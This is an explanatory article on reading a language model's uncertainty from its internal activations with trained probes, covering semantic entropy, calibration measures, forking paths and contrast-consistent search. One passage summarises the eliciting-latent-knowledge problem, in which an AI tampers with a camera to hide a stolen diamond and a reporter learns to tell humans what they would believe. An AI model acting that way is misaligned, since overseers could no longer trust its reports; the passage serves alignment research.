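# Reading a Language Model's Uncertainty from Its Internal Activations

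## What it means for a language model to be uncertain

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, and its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a number that tracks how likely the answer is to be right. One branch of this work looks for that number in the model's activations, or hidden states, which are the intermediate values the model computes on its way to an output. Researchers read these values with probes, small classifiers that they train separately to predict some property from the activations.

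A probe can pick up differences between answers that read as equally confident. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, for the birth years of thousands of notable people. The model correctly answered "1809" for Charles Darwin, but it answered "1972" for the American wrestler Yokozuna, who was born in 1966. Both answers were just a year, so neither reads as more confident than the other. The researchers also used a probe to score the model's activations at the end of each question, before it produced any of the answer. Darwin had one of the highest scores of any right answer. Yokozuna had one of the lowest of any wrong answer, close to the score for a question to which the model replied that it did not know.

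The probe also makes mistakes. Mistral dated A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late, and the probe gave that answer one of the highest scores among the wrong answers. The score is a position on a line from typical wrong answers to typical right ones. It is not a probability, and converting it into one, such as "30% likely to be right", takes a further step.

### Tokens, activations and probes

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises each token's vector based on the tokens before it. The activations are these vectors, one for each token at each layer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies two open models. One of them, Qwen3-14B, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each vector, so it produces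 about 200,000 numbers for each token.

The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, so the same question can get different answers. Many recent models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

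Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the options. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split gives about 0.08 bits.

A linear probe computes p = σ(w·h + b). It multiplies each number in a vector of activations, h, by a learned weight from w, adds the results and a constant, b, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, leaving the language model unchanged. If the probe can predict something from the activations, they contain information about it, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

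### Three things that go by one name

People call a language model "uncertain" in at least three senses. The first is spread over wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model that splits its probability between those two has a higher entropy than one that always uses the same phrase, though both models always name the same man. The second is spread over answers, which can be measured only after grouping the wordings that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy is the entropy of those groups. The third is the chance that the answer is wrong, which can't be determined from the model's output distribution alone because it depends on facts about the world.

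The spread of a model's answers and its chance of error often rise together, so people use one to estimate the other. But a model can also give widely varied answers that are mostly correct. Owain Evans suggested an example to Kadavath and colleagues in which the model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would seldom repeat itself and would still be right about three times in four.

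The opposite case, in which a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, is more troublesome. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers, at a temperature of 0.5, to each question a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original, and counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. On a set of science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly, so scale seems to remove the errors that are easiest to catch.

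Tan and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate such errors from right answers. With Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, semantic entropy ranked a right answer above an inconsistent error 91% of the time, but above a self-consistent error only 44% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Much of that drop follows from the definition, since semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, and self-consistent errors hardly differ at all. A probe on the same model's activations fell from 96% to 85%, which is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. The activations still carry some information about these errors, but less. Xi and colleagues found much the same with multiple-choice questions whose options they shuffled. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in every order, its probe still gave that answer a score of about 0.67, perhaps because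 a firmly learned falsehood produces activations much like those for a known fact.

### Missing knowledge and questions with no single answer

An older distinction from statistics divides uncertainty by its cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or context reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin. Extra training would not help a model predict its flips correctly more than half the time.

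As *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out, a language model may know the answer to a question and still produce several valid responses, because the question is ambiguous or because many phrasings are equally correct. A flat distribution over answers is therefore hard to interpret on its own, since it could mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question allows several. Most work on probes avoids this difficulty by using trivia and mathematics, where each question should have one right answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the ambiguity left in its benchmarks as negligible, but acknowledges that fully separating the two kinds of uncertainty is difficult.

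The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what information is available. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, classifies ambiguous prompts as aleatoric uncertainty, yet one clarifying question to the user would often remove the ambiguity. The same survey treats multi-step reasoning as a mixture of both. Sampling adds further randomness, since a model may answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way division "too crude" for language models, and it is probably too crude to be a complete taxonomy. It remains useful because the remedies differ. A model that lacks a fact needs a better-informed source, whereas a model given an ambiguous question needs to ask what the user meant.

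### Ranking, calibration and coverage

The percentages from Tan and colleagues are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure of how likely a score is to rank a random right answer above a random wrong one. Suppose two right answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

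How much a high AUROC shows depends on which answers are paired. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes comparisons across questions from comparisons between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A probe can succeed at the first kind, but not the second, just by recognising hard questions. Xi and colleagues trained probes on two models and tested them on four sets of factual questions. On every set, the AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower within single questions than across questions. For Qwen3-14B, the within-question AUROC was 0.650 overall. Such a probe is better at identifying which questions the model can answer than at choosing among its answers to one question.

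What the probe learned to predict also matters. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems and trained a linear probe to detect them. The probe achieved an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups they tried. But it was close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the model's final answer wrong, since models sometimes recover.

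Calibration is a separate matter from ranking. A score is calibrated if, among the answers that get 0.7, about 70% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up the mismatch. One sorts the answers into bins by their score, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average score − accuracy|

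Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of them are right. It gives another 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in the first bin and matches it in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

Expected calibration error (ECE) figures from different papers are not always comparable. Xi and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Small samples also tend to inflate ECE. Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on about 10,000 answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on random subsets of 500.

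A system can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If 50 right answers all score 0.95 and 50 wrong ones all score 0.85, the AUROC is 1.0 because every right answer outranks every wrong one. But the ECE is 0.45, and anyone who took the 0.85 scores as probabilities would trust 50 false answers. A system that gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has the opposite problem. Its ECE is zero, but its scores are useless for choosing between answers.

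AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores are ranked, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged. Xi and colleagues rescaled the confidence that Qwen3-14B states in words to match its accuracy on trivia questions. On new questions from the same dataset, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013, while the AUROC stayed at 0.825. On three other datasets, the rescaled numbers were still off by 0.274 on average. Rescaling may therefore work only for the kind of question used to fit it.

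Two other common measures are the Brier score and coverage. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Poor ranking and poor calibration both raise it. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers rather than declines. In the example with 200 answers, a system that answered everything would have a coverage of 100% and be right 70% of the time. If it answered only where its confidence was 0.9, coverage would drop to 50% and accuracy would rise to 80%.

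### Where to look for uncertainty

There are four places to look, and they differ in what they cost and in who can use them.

| Signal | What one measures | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, or the entropy at each step | Almost none | An interface that returns probabilities |
| Repeated samples | How far several answers to one question agree in meaning | Several more answers, often ten or more | Text only |
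| The model's own statement | A confidence in words or numbers | A few tokens | Text only |
| Activations | The output of a trained probe | Very little per answer, but the probe needs labelled examples first | The model's weights |

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they mix doubt about facts with doubt about phrasing. In tests by Xi and colleagues, the average probability of Qwen3-14B's answer tokens separated correct trivia answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.636. Comparing repeated samples avoids the phrasing problem, but it requires running the model many times and doesn't catch errors that the model repeats.

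Language models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it directly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which models from six laboratories had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In one arm of the test, they gave ratings above 80 to 120 of 167 wrong answers. That share drops to about half under a second scoring method, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but confident errors were common under every method.

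Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Once trained, a probe adds almost no compute, because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy, which takes far more compute.

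Whether a model's activations add anything to what its output shows depends on the data. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines the half of a model's yes-or-no judgements in which it was most confident. The error rate among these ranged from 12% on one dataset to 39% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, probes trained on activations detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, for every model. Results on the other datasets were uneven, as might be expected where there are few confident errors to find.

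The practical obstacle is that reading the activations requires the model's weights, which only the developer has unless the model is open. A customer who uses a model through a text interface has, at most, the other signals of uncertainty.

### P(True), P(IK) and latent knowledge

Much of this work goes back to a 2022 study in which Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked two questions about language models of up to 52 billion parameters.

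"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether a model can judge an answer it has already given. The researchers sampled an answer from the model, put it back into the prompt, and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gave to "true". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly close to 50% and poorly calibrated. It improved when the prompt included 20 examples, and also when it listed several of the model's other attempts at the same question. With these changes, answers with a P(True) above 50% were substantially more accurate than answers in general.

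The second question was whether a model can predict, before proposing an answer, that it will get a question right. The researchers called this probability P(IK), the "probability that I know", and trained the model to predict it through a value head, an extra output that produces a single number. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 30 times, with 20 copies labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The head thus learned to predict the share of right answers, here two thirds. They applied the training loss only at the last token of the question. They also trained the whole model along with the head, whereas a probe in the strict sense leaves the model unchanged. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to predict its own success, a weaker claim than that its activations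 already contained the prediction.

The researchers trained the predictor on trivia alone, then tested it on new trivia questions and on other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.864 on the trivia and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school math word problems and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages. Adding all the other tasks except the word problems to the training data raised every figure, including the one for word problems, which rose to 0.752.

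The trivia-trained predictor's calibration transferred to other tasks less well than its ranking did. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to everything. On arithmetic, it ranked questions better than it did on trivia, but its scores were poorly calibrated, so its Brier score was worse (0.194 on arithmetic against 0.151 on trivia).

Some of the transfer is hard to explain by topic alone. P(IK) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, though no training example had included an article. Good hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), misleading hints raised it less, and irrelevant hints lowered it.

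Kadavath and colleagues raised the main objection themselves, that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anybody rather than anything particular to the model. To check, they compared two models with the same design but different training data on the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. The prediction therefore reflects something specific to each model, but a gap of about six points is small, and general difficulty could account for much of the rest of the prediction.

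Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, had a further reason to care, because a model's answers may leave out information it has computed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine after the diamond is gone. To predict that picture accurately, the model must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem is to train it to report such facts when no human can check them. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the usual approach as some variation on asking the model what it thinks. Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail even after training on questions with known answers. The reporter, the component trained to answer questions,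 might translate what the model has worked out, or it might only predict what a human would believe after seeing the video. Both methods give the same answers wherever the humans are right, so the training data cannot determine which one the reporter learns. Reading activations directly avoids relying on the model's own answers, but a probe also learns from labels, so the same ambiguity returns wherever people cannot supply correct ones.

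## Choosing which kind of uncertainty to predict

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels measure. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong answer each time. A researcher who labels answers by correctness will mark this one wrong, but one who labels questions by how much the sampled answers vary will mark this question as low uncertainty. Probes trained on these two sets of labels will tend to give opposite results for the question, even though both use the same activations and work as intended.

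Researchers have tried at least four targets: whether the answer is correct, how much sampled answers vary in meaning, which final answers a half-written text could still lead to, and a split between true and false that the training procedure finds without labels. The targets differ in how hard their labels are to obtain and in which errors they leave out.

### Correctness of the answer

The most direct target is whether the model's answer is right. To produce the labels, a program, a person or another language model checks the model's responses against known answers. Of the four targets, only this one uses facts outside the model, so only its labels mark a firmly learned falsehood as an error. A probe trained on these labels can still miss such errors. Xi and colleagues' correctness probe gave fairly high scores to wrong answers that the model chose every time.

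Labelling a model's answers as right or wrong requires an answer key, so questions with no known answer can't be used. If the key lists only one of two acceptable answers, the other will be labelled wrong, and the probe will be trained on that mistake. Even when the labels are accurate, a probe can learn to predict errors from a question's topic. If a model does well on the geography questions in the training set and badly on the sports questions, the probe can predict errors there by recognising sports, but this won't help on a test about medicine.

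### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, doesn't require an answer key. One samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, and a second language model checks whether each answer entails (logically implies) another. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. "It's in Paris" entails "It's in France", but not the other way round, so they go into separate groups. The software takes the answers one at a time, adds each to a group where it matches a member, and starts a new group if it matches none.

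The entropy of the groups is then

H = −Σ (cₖ ÷ N) ln(cₖ ÷ N)

where cₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the number of samples. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.80. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30.

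*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) prints the number of groups as the divisor, where the number of samples, N, should be. In this example, the "probabilities" would then be 7/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to more than 3. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) gives the formula with the correct divisor.

Ten samples also give a rather rough estimate. A model that gives a different answer 5% of the time will still produce ten matching answers in about 60% of attempts, and its measured entropy will then be zero. More samples would help, but each one requires another run of the model, and the number of entailment checks grows with the square of the number of samples. Ciosek and colleagues needed fewer samples with a Bayesian estimator, which starts from a prior assumption about how meanings are distributed and also uses the probability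 the model gave to each sampled answer. It can stop early on easy questions, and on average it needed 59% as many samples as the original method to detect false answers equally well.

### Semantic entropy probes

Once trained, a probe can estimate uncertainty without sampling. Kossen and colleagues showed this in 2024, with models that are now old. For each training question, they had the model write one answer, always taking the most probable token, and stored the activations. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed the label from the semantic entropy of those ten.

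A linear probe learned to predict whether a question's entropy was high or low, a simpler label than the entropy itself. The cut-off was chosen to keep the values in each group as close as possible to that group's average. The training sets had only about 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for full-sentence answers. The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and the biomedical BioASQ. The short answers came from Llama-2 (7B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, and the full-sentence answers from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B.

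On short answers, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when they read the last token of the question, before the model had started its answer. Some of the best scores came from BioASQ, which contains many yes-no questions. These tend to have low entropy because they allow few distinct answers, so a probe could do well just by recognising them. Kossen and colleagues suspect that their probe did this, because it scored highly even in early layers.

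A further test makes it less likely that the probes only detect the type of question. The researchers took a probe trained on trivia questions without supporting passages and tested it on prompts that included a passage containing the answer. With the passages, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

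On questions from the training datasets, the entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. Across models, the average gap in AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe to 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe. When the researchers trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others, the entropy probe had the higher AUROC for every model, by between 0.022 and 0.105. Computing semantic entropy from ten fresh samples still worked better than either probe.

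Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why entropy probes transfer better. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so its activations may represent it more directly than they represent correctness, which depends on outside facts and on noisy marking. Their finding that probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness on familiar data supports this explanation. Correctness probes may also learn shortcuts, such as relying on the topic, that stop working on a new dataset. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and both could be true. Either way, an entropy probe can detect errors only to the extent that errors coincide with varied answers.

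### The outcome distribution

Semantic entropy describes the answers a model might give from the moment it starts writing, but a model that reasons in text may commit to one of them partway through. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for these points with a method they call Forking Paths Analysis. They took a text GPT-3.5 had written and, at every token position, listed the possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They inserted each one in turn, had GPT-3.5 finish the text 30 times from there, and used a second model to extract the final answers.

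The result at each position is an outcome distribution, which gives every final answer a share. Leaving aside a further weighting of the continuations by their own probability, the share of answer a is

Σ p(w) × (share of continuations from w that end in a)

summed over the possible next tokens w. Suppose a model is naming the British head of state and is about to write the current year. It writes "2021" with a probability of 0.4 and "2024" with a probability of 0.6. If 90% of the continuations from "2021" end in "Queen Elizabeth", and 5% of those from "2024" do, her share is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39.

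One of their questions depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The leading final answer was the right one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where the model wrote that the actress was Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. From then on, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer. Confidence in the leading answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, so a score read only at the end would not have shown the earlier uncertainty.

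The researchers' statistical test found at least one such fork in 63% of the texts for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 43% of those for general-knowledge exam questions, and in none of those for a coin-flipping puzzle. Some forks were in places where a reader wouldn't look. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model next wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

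This resampling took about a million tokens per text, which limited the study to 30 examples per task. To find out how little resampling is enough, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, built a reference dataset with nearly 9 million tokens per text, or 1.77 billion in total, from two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions. They drew 200 continuations for each likely next token, restarting Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 at every sentence.

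With this many samples, the outcome distribution was nearly flat or drifted slowly most of the time, with occasional abrupt changes at the forks. The jitter seen with fewer samples was mostly noise, because it fell in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of samples, as expected if the samples are independent. For an answer with a true share of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ S), which is about 9 percentage points with 30 samples and 3.5 with 200.

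Neighbouring positions mostly have the same distribution, so we can pool their samples. *Forking Fast* uses a program that looks for abrupt changes in the distribution, then averages the counts from nearby tokens that have no such change between them. For Llama, with restarts at every fourth token, this smoothing made 5 samples as accurate as 25 without it, and 30 as accurate as about 100, but it made no difference at 100 samples. The gains were larger with restarts at every token.

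Smoothing stops helping when the forks are large. It helped around forks that shifted at least 10% of the probability from some answers to others, but the advantage was gone at a threshold of 15%. On the 21 questions with forks of 20% or more, smoothing was slightly worse than the raw counts. Restarting only at every 16th token saved money but in effect missed the forks. Someone who wants to explain a particular error will probably care most about the largest forks, and those still need dense resampling.

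Training a probe to predict the outcome distribution doesn't require an answer key, and the trained probe could estimate the distribution from activations without resampling. But the distribution only measures which answers the model is likely to give, not whether they are true. In the actress question, the model is almost certain to give a false answer after the 34th token, so a probe that predicts the distribution correctly would report near-certainty there.

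### Truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues published in 2023, needs neither an answer key nor resampling. It starts from pairs of opposed statements, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no", of which exactly one is true. The procedure first subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a probe that gives the two statements the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, choosing the weights that minimise

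(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the pairs. The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other is small when one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ changes nothing, so the training can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Someone has to settle that afterwards.

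The penalty on 0.5 pushes the probe toward true or false even if the model has no information about the statement. Huang and Kwon (2023), in *Does It Know?*, introduced a version that sorts statements into true, false and uncertain, again without labels. Setting aside the statements classified as uncertain raised accuracy on the rest across several models and tasks. They also built a test set of true and falsified facts from dated news articles. A model can't have learned about events that happened after its training data ends, so these events provide a rare independent check on whether the probe chooses "uncertain" when the model lacks information.

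The main objection is that truth isn't the only property that satisfies the loss. Suppose each prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is "yes" or "no". In every pair, exactly one statement matches her opinion. A probe for agreement with Alice would have as low a loss as a probe for truth, and if her opinion stands out more in the activations, training may well produce that probe instead. Kossen and colleagues cite work by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues that questions the method's validity. Adding an "uncertain" class doesn't remove the objection, since Alice's opinion can be unclear too. Christiano and colleagues raised much the same difficulty about a reporter that learns what a human would believe. Testing the probe on questions with known answers can reveal the mistake, but that requires labels again and offers little reassurance about questions that nobody can check.

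### Where the spread of answers misleads

Semantic entropy and the outcome distribution both depend on how varied a model's answers are, and variety is an unreliable sign of error in two situations. The first is the self-consistent error, which Tan and colleagues found semantic entropy detects no better than guessing. A probe trained on semantic entropy has the same problem, because its training labels put these errors in the "low" class along with the right answers. More training data would only make the probe better at reproducing those labels. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that most current methods measure whether a model agrees with itself and that treating this as a measure of correctness is a category error. This fairly describes semantic entropy, but it goes too far if it implies that agreement carries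 no information about correctness, since trivia tests show that it does.

The other situation is a question with several good answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why such questions matter by dividing the model's expected loss into two parts:

cross-entropy(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over answers and p\* is the true one. H(p\*) is the entropy of the true answers, which no model can reduce. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty as KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from p\*.

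If only one answer is right, H(p\*) is zero and the divergence is −ln of the probability that the model gives that answer. A model with high entropy can't give any answer a high probability, including the right one, so its epistemic uncertainty must be high. A model with low entropy may be confidently wrong, but if it is accurate on average, low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty, which is why semantic entropy works on trivia.

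The guarantee no longer holds when there are several valid answers. Suppose a model splits its probability equally between two answers. If the truth is also an even split, the divergence is zero and the model has nothing to learn. If only one of the answers is right, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model's distribution is identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only that distribution gives the same result for both.

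Activations might contain more than the answer distribution does, so the proof doesn't cover probes. Tomov and colleagues tested probes directly. They took two sets of questions with several valid answers and estimated each answer's true share from how often Wikipedia mentions it. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, giving shares of 0.67 and 0.33. They then scored how well each method ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on ordinary trivia but only 0.52 to 0.67 on the questions with several answers. Linear probes did worse than semantic entropy on trivia for most models, and fell to between 0.56 and 0.65 on the questions with several answers.

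How much this matters depends on whether one accepts the definition. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time has a divergence of about 0.89 from those Wikipedia shares, more than a model that is split evenly between a right and a wrong answer on a trivia question. But both of its answers are right, so someone who needs only one valid answer would have no reason to worry about the divergence. The results are therefore a bigger problem for separating ignorance from real variety than for detecting wrong answers.

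*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses right and wrong answers instead. It has 539 sets of matched questions. Each set includes a version with one answer, a version with several acceptable answers (such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War) and a version too vague to answer. The study scored 16 output-based methods on five models, where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting the worst ones first. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 on the single-answer questions to 0.43 on those with several answers. The score for confidence that the models stated in words fell from 0.61 to 0.26, though this varied a lot by model.

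Vague questions caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked what the user meant. They usually picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Semantic entropy can therefore be too high when a question has many good answers and too low when it is vague, and a single threshold can't correct for both.

Using labels from a language model, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) estimate in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that even in TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset, about 16% of questions are ambiguous. They suggest predicting ambiguity separately, then using that prediction to decide how far to trust an uncertainty score. This improved some scores' results by more than ten points on the same rejection measure, scaled to 100.

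Activations seem to help detect ambiguity in some cases. On AmbigQA, a dataset built around ambiguous questions, a classifier using a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.73, against about 0.54 for the usual uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA, the activations gave an AUROC of 0.56, no better than the usual scores. The signal may be weaker there, or the labels may be noisier.

### Predicting what a larger model would know

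Another way to separate a model's lack of knowledge from the variety of reasonable continuations is to use a larger model as the reference. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) did this for single tokens. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, and more knowledge wouldn't narrow them down much.

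The researchers collected tokens at which a small model, LLaMA 7B, was uncertain, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled a token knowable if a larger LLaMA model had an entropy close to zero there, and unknowable if the larger model was as uncertain as the small one. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 when trained and tested on Wikipedia articles, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the larger model. The small model's own entropy gave 0.54, barely better than guessing, as expected when all the tokens come from the same narrow entropy band. Without further training, the probe reached 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forum posts. A probe for a smaller pair of models from the Pythia family transferred less well, with its AUROC falling from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code.

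These figures slightly overstate the probe's accuracy, because the researchers left out tokens where the larger model was only moderately confident. When they included those tokens, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75% for one pair of models. The labels also don't distinguish facts that neither model has learned from tokens that nobody could predict, so "unknowable" only means that the larger model couldn't predict the token.

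The researchers also tried a version without training. They put one of the small model's guesses into the prompt as if it came from another document, then checked whether the model copied it. They expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked a fact, but to narrow its predictions less if the text could reasonably continue in several ways. The AUROC was about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B and close to 0.5 for the Pythia models.

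Ahdritz and colleagues tested their probes on a quite different task from Tomov and colleagues, which may explain why the former got strong results while the latter's probes could hardly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues predicted whether a larger model would be sure of the next token, on a balanced set with the borderline cases removed. Tomov and colleagues predicted how far a whole distribution of answers was from one based on Wikipedia counts, using only activations from the end of the question. A model's activations could easily support the first, easier prediction without supporting the second.

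### Matching the target to the use

Which kind of uncertainty a probe should predict depends on how its score will be used.

| Use | Target | Labels needed | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag wrong answers to familiar kinds of question | Correctness | Questions with an answer key | Errors on new kinds of question, and any mistakes in the key |
| Flag unreliable answers on varied topics, without an answer key | Semantic entropy | About ten sampled answers per training question | Wrong answers that the model repeats |
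| Find where a piece of reasoning settled on its answer | Outcome distribution | Many continuations from each point in the text | Wrong answers that nearly every continuation reaches |
| Explore statements that are hard to label | Contrast-consistent search | Pairs of opposed statements, plus some known cases as a check | Hard to say, since the probe may track something other than truth |
| Decide whether to consult a larger model | The larger model's confidence | The larger model's predictions on the same text | Facts that the larger model also lacks |
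| Decide whether to ask what the user meant | Ambiguity of the question | Questions marked as clear or ambiguous | Wrong answers to clear questions |

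## Training a probe on the model's activations

Once researchers have chosen what a probe should predict, they train it with ordinary supervised learning. Training a probe to predict whether an answer is right takes eight steps.

1. Collect questions with known answers, preferably of the kind the finished system will face. A thousand is often enough.
2. Have the model answer them, usually by always taking the most probable token, so that each question gets one reproducible answer.
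3. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Save the model's activations. It is common to keep only a few positions, such as the last token of the question or of the answer.
5. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, with the same share of errors in each.
6. Train a probe for each candidate layer and token, and keep the one that does best on the validation set.
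7. Adjust the probe's probabilities on answers that played no part in its training, so that they match the accuracy observed there.
8. Choose a threshold, the score below which the system will treat an answer as doubtful.

The test set stays unused until the end, because when many layers are compared on the same data, the best score tends to overstate how good that layer is. With 100 right and 100 wrong validation answers, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of 40 layers will rank first partly by luck. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) used 65% of their examples for training, 15% for validation and 20% for testing, and compared 64 settings of their probe on the validation set alone.

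### The linear probe and its loss

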